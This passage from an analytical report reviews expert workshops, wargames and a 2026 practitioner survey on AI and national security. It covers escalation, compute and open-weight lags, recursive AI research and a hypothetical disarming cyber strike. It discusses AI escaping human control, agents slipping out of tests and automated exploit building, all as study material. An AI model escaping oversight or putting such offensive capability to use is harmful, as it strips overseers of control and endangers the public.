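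| Effect on US-China escalation risk | 54% increase, 7% reduce, 27% uncertain, 12% other | Up to 111 |
| Cyber attack against cyber defense | 57% expect AI to favor attackers in the near term | 42 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 50% concerned, 29% neutral or mixed, 21% positive | 42 |
| Biological and chemical attack against defense | 52% say AI favors attack, 24% rough balance, 12% favors defense, 12% uncertain | 25 |

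A decision cycle is the time it takes to notice something, decide what to do and act. Suppose AI systems on both sides of a naval standoff can recommend a strike within seconds. A commander who takes ten minutes to check the recommendation may lose ships, but approving it at once effectively leaves the decision to the AI. The survey respondents' top concern was that officers might have no time to check such recommendations, whereas participants in the 2023 workshop had worried that officers would trust machines too much.

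The second-ranked concern was weapons that kill without human authorization, and the third was that an adversary's AI would erode US technological superiority. Concerns received three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and were ranked by their average score across all respondents. A concern can therefore rank high because a few people put it first or because many put it third. Nobody placed "no concerns" in their top three.

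Enthusiasm for military AI was nearly as widespread, with only 2 percent of respondents seeing no significant opportunity in it. The two most popular uses were cyber defense and intelligence analysis. Both involve sorting more information than people can read, and neither requires a machine to fire a weapon. Respondents who divided 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology gave software and cybersecurity an average of 22. An equal split would have given each combination about 17, so the preference was mild.

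Of the 42 specialists who answered the cybersecurity section, 81 percent thought AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability on the list, yet most expected attackers to gain more at first. Both can be true, because an AI that finds software flaws helps a large bank that can repair them within days, while a rural water company with one technician may leave the same flaws open for months. Respondents thought poorly funded operators like this faced the greatest danger, and that attackers would mostly use AI to exploit ordinary weaknesses faster rather than to invent new kinds of attack.

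Among the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions, 76 percent expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability. The nuclear panel at Livermore in 2024 was much less worried about AI competition, but the two groups were different people answering different questions, so the contrast does not show that anyone changed their mind. The 2026 respondents most feared an accident, such as a false warning during a crisis that pushes leaders to launch. They trusted AI somewhat for protective tasks but almost not at all for command.

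The biological results come from only 25 people, and the 52 percent who thought AI favored attackers were 13 of them. The 70 percent figure that a contributor misquoted at the launch comes from the same group.

### Where respondents would draw lines

Ninety-six percent of respondents agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems on its own. Smaller majorities would forbid AI-initiated military actions that could escalate a conflict between states (70 percent), autonomous cyber operations (67 percent), and lethal weapons that act without human authorization (56 percent).

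The last figure is low for the second-ranked military concern. Some respondents may worry about such weapons but doubt that rivals would obey a ban. Others may want to keep automatic defenses against incoming missiles because there isn't always time to wait for a person. Asked more broadly whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, 61 percent said yes and 10 percent said no. Most of the 14 people who chose "Other" gave conditional support but questioned whether anyone could enforce an agreement.

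More than a third of respondents rated the lack of international norms for military AI as extremely concerning, the top score on a five-point scale. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, no other diplomatic risk received a single top score. This result seems to need checking, because it would be surprising if none of about 100 people gave any other diplomatic risk the top score. An error in the question or the data could explain it.

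### What respondents thought would slow adoption

The survey also let respondents write about what would help or hinder the armed forces in using AI. Researchers used language models to find themes in the answers, then read the full text to check and refine the results. The main obstacles respondents described were a shortage of skills, badly organized data and slow procurement.

Respondents brought up skills most often. They wanted people throughout the armed forces who understood what AI can do and where it fails, and they thought the government had too few of them. The shortage leaves agencies dependent on the companies that sell them models, as players in the European exercises had found. Several respondents feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy for profit. Cybersecurity Dive treated the government's inability to check AI companies' claims as one of the survey's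 key findings.

Data was the main technical obstacle. Armed forces keep records in separate systems that often cannot exchange information, and classification rules further restrict sharing. For example, a model that predicts when aircraft will need spare parts requires maintenance logs, flight records and warehouse inventories. If three offices hold these records in incompatible formats, and one set is classified, a better model will not help much. One respondent thought success would depend more on how the military organizes its data than on talent or compute.

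Roughly a quarter of the answers about constraints mentioned slow or outdated purchasing. Some respondents blamed the culture behind the rules, in which an official may suffer more for a program that fails than for one that never starts. They wanted leaders to permit experiments and accept some failures. Livermore panelists had seen similar adoption problems in China, Russia and the United States.

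The paper calls skills the "central enabler", data the "binding technical constraint" and bureaucracy the main obstacle, but it gives a rough share of respondents only for procurement. Readers can conclude that all three came up often, but not which one most respondents would fix first.

In the multiple-choice answers, too, 59 percent named speed of response as a major gap in defending against AI threats, ahead of legal and regulatory frameworks at 48 percent and cooperation between government and business at 38 percent. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. The same group also feared that military decisions would become too fast. The two concerns are about different processes. An AI system might recommend a strike in seconds, while the agency that should have tested it takes two years to sign a contract.

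### Conflict and escalation

The largest group of respondents, 32 percent, did not know how AI would change conflict. Another 42 percent expected more fighting, but were split between those who predicted a new great-power conflict and those who predicted more frequent regional ones. That difference matters for deciding what equipment to buy and what to train troops for.

Respondents were surer about the United States and China. A thin majority, 54 percent, expected AI to increase the risk of escalation. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and this sample was not random. The direction is much clearer, because more than seven times as many respondents expected the risk to rise as expected it to fall.

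Someone can consistently expect a higher risk of escalation and still be unsure how conflict will change. For example, a person who thinks AI raises the yearly chance of a US-China war from 1 percent to 2 percent would correctly say that the risk has increased, but would still expect no war in most years.

### Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. This is stricter than requiring systems to match people across most intellectual work, so respondents may have given later dates than they would have under that looser definition.

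Respondents gave the years by which they thought each event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The median best guess for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected it by 2035. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) adds that the median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040. Several respondents wrote that their forecasts had moved earlier in recent months, so someone who answered in early May might have answered differently by July.

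Nineteen people, about one in six, put at least one set of years in an impossible order, for instance with the 90 percent year before the 50 percent year. The researchers reversed two sets that were exactly backward. For the other 17 people, they kept only the middle forecast. This suggests that some experienced officials were not used to expressing uncertainty in this form, but we can infer little from it about whether their best guesses were sensible.

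The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, six years after the median forecast of 2032 for AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report a median gap of five years between the two. Both figures can be right because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. For example, three people who expect AGI in 2030, 2032 and 2040, and superintelligence in 2038, 2037 and 2042 respectively, would produce these results.

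Twenty respondents said the step to superintelligence would never happen. The paper does not specify whether the 2038 median includes them. If it excludes them, the median for the whole group would be later. Some respondents rejected the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", arguing that they are poor guides for policy and that companies define them to attract investment.

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. Only 5 percent were very confident. Respondents also wrote that no agency has an agreed process for deciding how to act on a warning sign, so even a clear one might not help much.

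### Two camps behind one median

Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, but it represents the group poorly because the answers clustered toward both ends of the scale. A quarter of respondents gave 15 percent or less, and another quarter gave 75 percent or more.

For example, suppose nine people put the chance of loss of control at 5, 10, 15, 20, 33, 70, 75, 80 and 90 percent. The median is 33, but no other answer is within ten points of it. Four of the others consider loss of control unlikely, and four consider it probable. A policy designed for a one-in-three chance would seem excessive to the first four and reckless to the other four.

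The institute's press release said that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but 33 percent was the median estimate of how likely that was. The published figures show only that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought it more likely than not. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch and described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen, although at least half of them had put the chance at one in three or less. DiMolfetta's headline was more cautious, saying that dozens of officials see at least a 10 percent chance, and 87 percent of respondents did give an answer that high.

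Some of the division may come from respondents understanding the question differently. The survey report describes AI operating outside human control, while the press release adds that there would be no way to regain it. An agent that escapes a test for an afternoon would fit the first description but not the second. The questionnaire was not published, so readers can't check which wording respondents saw. Respondents may also have been thinking of a slow handover, in which people keep delegating decisions until they no longer know how to take them back. Thirty-nine percent ranked this kind of handover among the top three AI threats to US security.

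The answers about catastrophe support the idea that many respondents had something milder than a takeover in mind. Only 26 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. The estimates for catastrophe were much lower than those for loss of control, even though the catastrophe question covered about 24 years and the loss-of-control question only ten. Many respondents seem to think that people could lose control of AI and then either regain it or live with the result.

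None of the 42 specialists who answered the cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its limits, and 48 percent said regaining control would depend entirely on how the system was built. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the lead author is sure the AI incidents disclosed after the survey closed would have influenced the results.

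The published tables do not show who belongs to each camp. Defense officials might have given low estimates and technology specialists high ones, which would suggest that the two groups need to share information. Or each profession might have been evenly divided. That would mean that people with similar knowledge and careers still reach opposite conclusions, which more meetings between professions would not fix.

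### The 61 percent who found the risk unacceptable

The survey's most striking headline is that 61 percent put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure rests on 56 people, about half the sample, who gave a usable answer both about the size of the risk and about the most that society should accept in return for AI leadership. In numbers of people, the result is approximately this:

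- 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit
- 9 put it in the same range
- 22 put it in a lower range

Only the 25 clearly thought the risk exceeded their threshold. Someone who estimated the risk at 2 percent and would have accepted 4 percent could have chosen the same range for both answers and still been counted in the 61 percent. The 25 are a minority of the 56, although according to a chart title in the survey report, "most experts" placed the risk above their own threshold.

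Not all of the other respondents were undecided about AI. Twenty-four percent of those who answered the question about acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to name a limit. Some may have thought that no number could capture the choice, since whether a 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths is acceptable could depend on whether a person expects AI to cure cancer or to improve advertising. The 34 people in the first two groups are 31 percent of the full sample, so the foreword is wrong to say that "a majority of respondents" hold this view.

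The foreword also describes respondents' preferred balance between speed and safety as tilted toward caution, but the margin was only three percentage points. Thirty-two percent leaned toward safety, 29 percent toward speed, and 38 percent chose a balance. Respondents were clearer about what not to build first, with only 10 percent giving priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although most expect human-level general systems by 2032.

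### The question of decisive advantage

None of the published results directly shows whether respondents think a lead in AI could let one great power impose its will on another. The paper's introduction warns that officials might treat AI as a "decisive war-winning weapon" in one area while dismissing it in another, but neither the main findings nor the additional charts report how many respondents see it as such a weapon. The survey may have included an unpublished question about this.

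The closest result is the third-ranked military concern, that adversary AI would degrade US technological superiority. A respondent could fear this while thinking it impossible that the US would lose a war. Some of the 12 percent who answered "Other" on US-China escalation said the effect would depend on which country held the advantage, so they thought a lead would matter, though how much is unclear.

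Two written answers come closer, though each is one person's view. One respondent argued that the military that learns fastest will outperform others even if its AI is slightly worse. On that view, a willingness to reorganize could be worth more than a modest lead in software. The other respondent thought the decisive contest might be over whose models other countries' governments and armed forces adopt, which a state could win without having the most capable model.

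The published results also don't cover how long a lead would last or how widely the best AI will spread. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* does report how foreign policy experts expect leading AI capabilities to be distributed by 2035. Those experts agreed that governments are unprepared but disagreed on almost everything else.

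The next survey could describe two countries with the same ships, missiles and factories, one of which has AI models a year ahead of the other's. It could then ask whether the leader could force its rival to back down over something the rival considered vital. Repeating the question with a five-year lead, or with new weapons added, would show what respondents think makes an advantage decisive. The institute has invited outside researchers to analyze its data and has held a meeting to examine the results (Verma and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*). Further analysis could identify the two camps on loss of control, but it can't show what respondents think makes an advantage decisive, because the survey didn't collect those opinions.

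## What the groups kept agreeing on: compute, the spread of capability and slow military adoption

Four claims recur across the workshops, exercises and survey. One is that armed forces struggle to use AI that already exists. Panelists at Livermore raised this problem in 2024, and survey respondents in 2026 complained about slow procurement and disorganized data. The other claims are that chips, energy and money limit who can build the most advanced AI, that rivals and others soon obtain what the leaders have developed, and that governments cannot check AI companies' claims without outside help.

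The table compares the published record on each claim, using these labels:

- Repeated: the theme came up in separate runs with different players.
- Reported: the organizers describe a shared view but give no count.
- Raised: at least one participant or organizer made the point.
- Premise: the designers built the claim into a scenario.
- Disputed: participants argued about it.

A dash means that the published account records no clear view.

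| Convening | Chips, energy and money limit frontier AI | Others soon obtain the capability | Armed forces adopt slowly | Governments can't check AI claims alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, 2023 | – | Raised | – | Raised |
| Livermore workshop, 2024 | Reported | Reported, but left open for the best models | Reported | – |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Raised | Premise of some scenarios | Raised | – |
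| Robot Insurgency exercises | – | – | – | Repeated |
| Two Moonshots exercises | Disputed | – | – | Repeated |
| Capitol forum, 2025 | Raised | Raised | – | Reported |
| Viral Uplift exercises | – | Premise | – | – |
| European exercises | – | Premise | – | Reported |
| Survey of practitioners, 2026 | – | Raised | Reported | Reported |

None of the four claims is backed by a counted majority. The survey team counted many answers, but its evidence on military adoption comes from written comments that analysts sorted into themes. The claim about checking AI has the broadest support, with some record in six of the nine cases. The claim that military adoption is slow appears in only three, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from Livermore and the survey.

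A dash does not mean that a group disagreed. Players in a two-hour pandemic exercise, for example, had little reason to bring up military procurement. Premises are weak evidence of agreement because the exercise designers supplied them.

### Two meanings of "diffusion"

Organizers use "diffusion" for two different processes, sometimes in the same document. In one account, the Federation of American Scientists uses it both for China's effort to apply AI in existing industries and for the spread of advanced capabilities, which may leave governments less time to reduce the risks.

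Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first developer to rivals, other states or the public. Military adoption means armed forces buying, integrating and learning to use a capability that already exists. A navy could download a powerful model in an afternoon and still need years before it could use the model to plan repairs across the fleet, because it would have to approve the software, connect the model to its maintenance records and train people to notice the model's mistakes.

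The groups that discussed these issues mostly expected AI capability to spread quickly and armed forces to adopt it slowly. Buchanan and colleagues call it a truism that AI technologies are rapidly becoming available to new actors, but also report that the United States, China and Russia were all struggling to integrate AI. Both can be true because a rival that obtains a model still has to fit it into its own armed forces.

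When capabilities spread fast but adoption is slow, small attackers probably benefit most, because they have the least to integrate. A criminal hacker needs a model, some computing power and a target. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from security fixes that defenders had written but not yet delivered to users. Some survey respondents likewise said that the difficulty in cyber defense was deploying it widely.

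### Building AI and using it have different bottlenecks

The groups also said that chips, electricity and capital limit the building of frontier AI. At Livermore, participants added that researchers are hard to train, attract and keep. The groups said military use depends more on usable data, faster procurement and trained people.

A policy that affects access to compute may have no effect on military adoption, and vice versa. Export controls can keep advanced chips from a rival's laboratories, but they won't stop its army from using a model that is already public. Faster procurement can get software to a US brigade sooner, but it won't give American companies more chips.

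Data and skilled people appear on both lists, but the terms refer to different things. Players in Two Moonshots wanted to give AI laboratories new training data. The survey respondents worried about records that the armed forces already owned but could not combine. A laboratory may need a few exceptional researchers, while an army needs thousands of ordinary users who know when to distrust a model.

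Russia and China may have found a way to ease each other's shortages of AI capacity and combat data. Livermore participants noted in 2024 that Russia had a large amount of battlefield data from Ukraine that could improve Chinese models, though they had seen little cooperation by then. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde into a proposed exchange of Russian combat data for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone now in use has already benefited from the exchange.

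### A large gap in chips, a short gap in models

Figures from late 2026 strongly support the view that compute is scarce and unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI has also traced the effects of this imbalance at Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest data centers.

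Smuggling is another sign that chips are scarce. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions.

But China trails the United States by less in models than in chips. The computing capacity that the world adds each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate from one-seventh of the American total, it would take a little over two years to reach the current American level. Yet Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and these are months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers.

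Two organizations have measured that delay:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the models' hacking abilities. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.
- Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's version of that index for cyber skills.

| Period or date | Measured by | Ability | Delay behind the best closed models |
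|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Barry used different tests, so their cyber figures do not show that the delay grew after July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, gives a more direct comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer released its weights in November, performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the delay had stayed roughly the same while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

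These measurements provide an estimate missing from the Livermore panel, whose members expected open models to follow the leaders but did not say how long it would take. They also make the second turn of the European exercises, in which an open-weight rival equaled a leading model, more plausible. AISI's result suggests that such a rival might arrive in about five months.

The figures compare open models only with closed models that companies have released or shown to testers. A laboratory may have a stronger private system, so its lead could be longer than the figures suggest. A delay in months also does not measure the gap in capability. Epoch AI's four-month average corresponded to roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

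The delay may be short partly because AI is getting cheaper. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. A follower can therefore reach last year's level for much less than the leader spent. Extra chips still help the leader reach each level first and run more copies of its models. With seven times as many comparable chips, a country could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. How much a lead of a few months would matter in a war is a separate dispute.

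Some of the Livermore group's judgments have held up better than others. Its panelists expected a few companies and countries to keep control of the most advanced models, and so far they have. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI equal first on Epoch AI's index in October, with Google, also an American company, close behind. The panelists also expected Beijing to adopt open models to get around export controls. They were less accurate about Chinese chatbots such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they thought had quickly hit a performance ceiling. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

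Security agencies now seem to be planning for the spread of these abilities. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred that the agencies no longer thought they could keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. This is Uren's interpretation, but the warning itself suggests that people outside AGI workshops also expect these abilities to spread.

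Controls on chips can still be useful even if capability will spread anyway. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* argues that export controls and rules on cloud computing delay that spread for a limited period, which governments should use to build defenses. It recommends concentrating on whatever else an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm, because those things may stay scarce after the models are everywhere. For a biological weapon, they might include laboratory equipment and materials. Players in Viral Uplift wanted to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities but disagreed about whether to restrict models. A partial compromise, based on RAND's argument, would be to restrict models for as long as that works while preparing for their spread.

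### Is the Pentagon still slow?

US leaders have officially accepted that slow military adoption of AI is a problem. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not reliably do what people intend. In June a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to adopt frontier models faster and to rewrite its policy on autonomy in weapons. The annual defense law for 2026 had already provided for a Pentagon committee on the future of AI and a standard way to assess models.

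These documents are good evidence that leaders want faster adoption, but they don't show that soldiers and analysts are using AI any sooner. Leaders have issued strategies and set up committees before. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point to the "valley of death", the gap between a promising prototype and equipment in regular use, which has delayed technologies from cloud computing to drone swarms. The Pentagon could show progress by publishing the number of months between choosing a model and a typical unit using it for daily work.

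When a few companies make the best models, a supplier's conditions can slow military adoption as much as the military's own bureaucracy. The usual list of obstacles, which covers data, procurement and skills, leaves this out. In early 2026, contract negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the use of AI to target autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States, a dispute that better databases and faster purchasing rules would not have resolved.

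Iran and Turkey don't fit the pattern of slow adoption, since both had quickly become important drone producers. If the Ukrainian account is correct, neither does the Russian drone that benefited from Chinese AI. Smaller forces and countries at war may adopt particular weapons quickly even if large peacetime militaries take years to change their routines. Livermore participants also thought China's leaders could order people to use new technology, citing the mobile payment service WeChat Pay. This is weaker evidence, because getting shoppers to pay by phone is much easier than changing how an army fights, and the same workshop found the Chinese military short of skilled people.

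Adoption can also be too fast. In some of the Ottawa scenarios that Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote, countries hand over too many decisions to AI. Participants at the Capitol forum worried about automation in high-stakes military decisions and said the government should hold AI to the standards it applies to other weapons. Slow adoption is therefore a fault only when it comes from poor organization, and a delay for testing may be worthwhile.

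### Governments and the problem of testing

Players in both Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) and Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) wanted the government to be able to assess AI quickly. Survey respondents complained of years of underinvestment in testing and the lack of a reliable way to measure frontier models.

The survey's foreword, by Shanahan and Reiner, connects this weakness to data. They conclude from the Pentagon's early military AI projects that algorithms fail where the data are messiest, the testing is weakest and the stakes are highest. A model that recognizes trucks in clean test photographs might fail on smoke-filled battlefield images, and without realistic tests, commanders would discover this in combat.

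AISI is an important exception. It is a government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023 and produced some of the best evidence on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Its work shows that a government can build testing expertise if it pays for it. AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, but it still depends on companies for access to closed models, which people can use only through interfaces the companies control.

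A hacking test is also easier to judge than the company's AGI claim in Two Moonshots. Testers can see whether a model broke into a simulated network, but they have no agreed definition of AGI to test against.

### How independent were the groups?

RAND or the Future of Life Institute was involved in six of the nine cases. RAND ran Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift, and its European branch helped run the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND experts also attended the Capitol forum. The Future of Life Institute supported that forum and the 2026 survey.

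Individuals also connect the groups. Gregory Smith is an author of all three reports on RAND's US exercises, which also share some introductory text. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security, wrote a background paper for another roundtable in the Federation of American Scientists' series, and the survey team thanks him for his support. Jaan Tallinn, who helped fund RAND's exercises, co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

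Ideas can also pass from one event to the next. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on findings from tabletop exercises and earlier meetings when they designed their survey questions, so a theme in the survey may partly reflect what organizers had already heard. Shenk and colleagues used the same two-turn method as the other RAND teams, and that format may be part of the reason their players asked for similar kinds of preparation.

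Setting those six cases aside leaves Livermore, Ottawa and the 2023 workshop. Livermore alone still provides reported agreement on compute, the spread of capability and the difficulty of military integration, and Ottawa adds some support. The claim about testing becomes much weaker, since only the 2023 workshop touches on it. Livermore's summary doesn't name its participants, so some of them may also have attended later events.

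A conclusion can be true even if the groups that reached it share funding. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence for now, and a finding that armies are bad at buying software does little to support that ban. The claim about testing deserves more caution, because it supports spending that many of the organizers favor. AISI, whose work includes testing models, helped develop the European exercises in which players asked for independent experts.

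Participants' jobs may matter more than who paid for the meetings. In the survey, 85 percent of respondents worked professionally on the risks and opportunities of AI. They are well placed to notice slow adoption, but they may also be impatient for their colleagues to take AI more seriously. An infantry officer who has tried an AI tool and found it useless might think the same delay is sensible.

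One reply to these doubts is that people who reject the idea of AGI hold some of the same views. A few survey respondents thought AGI and superintelligence were useless concepts for policy, and one argued that AI could improve national security whether or not either arrived. According to a background paper for the Capitol forum, people who regard AI as a normal technology expect society to absorb it slowly, and think ever larger models may cost more without improving proportionately.

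This makes it less likely that the agreement on slow adoption and expensive compute merely reflects the views of people who expect AGI soon. The survey team has not published how AGI skeptics answered the questions about data, procurement and skills, and doing so would make the reply stronger. The two groups also draw different lessons from the same facts. Someone who expects AGI soon may think a chip shortage is the main thing delaying it, and want the government to help build more data centers. A skeptic may agree that chips are scarce and expensive, but conclude that the money would be better spent training soldiers to use the models they already have.

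## The main split: whether a lead in AI software alone would be militarily decisive

People who agree that AI capabilities spread quickly and that armed forces adopt them slowly still disagree about what a lead in AI would be worth. If a rival's models are only months behind, the leading country has to do something decisive within those months or find a way to lengthen its lead. Players in Two Moonshots disagreed about whether a lead could last, so they gave different advice.

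The dispute involves two claims. The first is that AI able to do the work of AI researchers could widen a country's lead even without more chips. The second is that a country could defeat a great power through computers alone, using AI for cyberattacks, intelligence and planning, even if that power still had its armed forces and nuclear weapons.

A person can accept one claim and reject the other. A nuclear strategist, for example, may accept every forecast of AI progress and still doubt that that progress would help anyone win a war against a nuclear power.

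### Can a lead grow without more chips?

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a closed workshop about the research claim. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held it in July 2025 for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The companies were already using their best models to help build better ones. One researcher said that models could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. But participants disagreed about what would happen as AI took over more of the work. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

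- Explosion: each improvement speeds up the next, and AI eventually makes research 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive as people working alone.
- Fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but further gains become so hard to find that progress levels off early.
- Amdahl's law: AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do hold back everything else.
- Expanding pie: progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

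Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, if AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI does half of all research tasks 100 times as fast as people, research as a whole only about doubles in speed, because people still do the other half at the old pace. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks at that speed, research goes about nine times as fast, and six months of work takes less than three weeks. A large lead is therefore possible despite a bottleneck, and its size depends on how much of the work the bottleneck covers.

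Chips are one possible bottleneck. An automated researcher with a promising idea still has to test it, often by training a model, and a thousand such researchers sharing one data center would spend much of their time waiting for chips. But better software gets more out of each chip. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), cites estimates that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling the number of chips about every six months, and that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times as fast.

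On these estimates, a short lead might matter much more in future. At the current pace, a country six months ahead gets about twice as much out of each chip as its rival. If software progress became three times as fast and the rival stayed six months behind, the leader would get eight times as much. At six times the pace, it would get 64 times as much. Even the eightfold advantage would matter about as much as America's sevenfold lead over China in chips.

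This calculation assumes that the rival can't copy the leader's methods and that experiments don't run short of computing power. Theft could undermine the first assumption. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and China could make the same plan.

Since the CSET workshop, people have argued less about whether AI can do research and more about how much difference that makes. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that described the companies as close to fully automating AI research. The think tank IFP examined the letter's argument and found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation. Full automation would not settle the research claim, because research is also highly automated in the fizzle that Toner and colleagues describe.

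### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma built a mathematical model to separate leads that fade from leads that grow. It follows two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. Leaving out the initial head start, the equation for quality is:

yearly change in the quality gap = λ × quality gap + β × gap in use

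The gaps are measured on a logarithmic scale. The number λ is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh the copying. The number β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it. If β is zero, the quality gap halves in less than five years when λ is −0.15 and doubles in about seven years when λ is 0.1.

A lead can also grow when λ is negative, because better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience and data that improve the AI. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when this loop is stronger than the forces that shrink the gaps in quality and use. Suppose each gap would fade at a rate of 0.2 a year on its own, so the product of the two rates is 0.04. If the effect of quality on use and the effect of use on quality each have a strength of 0.3, their product is 0.09, which exceeds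 0.04, and the lead grows. If each has a strength of 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the lead disappears.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with head starts of three, six, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the economies moved back toward balance. In just over half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those runs included AI research that accelerated itself. The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. When investment adjusted quickly, the hundredfold gap appeared in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a 24-month head start.

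These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew λ at random from between −0.3 and 0.5, which meant that more than 60 percent of the runs assumed self-accelerating research. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labor completely and that people can deploy it reliably. It is more useful for judging when to respond. Where research accelerated itself and the leader's income was already five times the follower's, even a strong combination of chip controls and limits on hardware expansion prevented the hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of cases.

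The model's results are also evidence against a quick victory. Even with self-accelerating research, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. Sytsma describes this income gap as a capacity for dominance, which a country would still have to turn into a means of defeating an army.

Participants at the CSET workshop were similarly split over whether AI good enough to automate AI research would also be good at most other things. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or repeated real-world experiments that nobody could rush. Even an AI that could design a better version of itself overnight might have to wait months to learn whether a new missile coating survives heat and salt water.

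### The case for a disarming cyber strike

A cyberattack avoids most of these delays, so it is central to the force claim. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gave its first owner a significant advantage. His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's defenses that it enabled a "splendid first cyber strike". In nuclear strategy, a "splendid" first strike destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them.

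For such a strike to be decisive against a great power, the argument needs roughly these steps:

1. A company develops AI that can do the work of a million top programmers on demand.
2. Its government uses the AI to find flaws in the rival's networks faster than the rival can repair them.
3. It gains secret access to many important systems and attacks them all at once.
4. The rival can't strike back through computers.
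5. The rival also loses the communications and supply systems that its forces need to fight.
6. The rival gives in without using its nuclear weapons.

Mitre's testimony covers the starting point and the disabled cyber response. Mitre added that such an advantage could upset the military balance in important regions, but did not argue that it would stop a nuclear response. The claim of a decisive advantage depends on stopping that nuclear response, a step added to RAND's best-known example.

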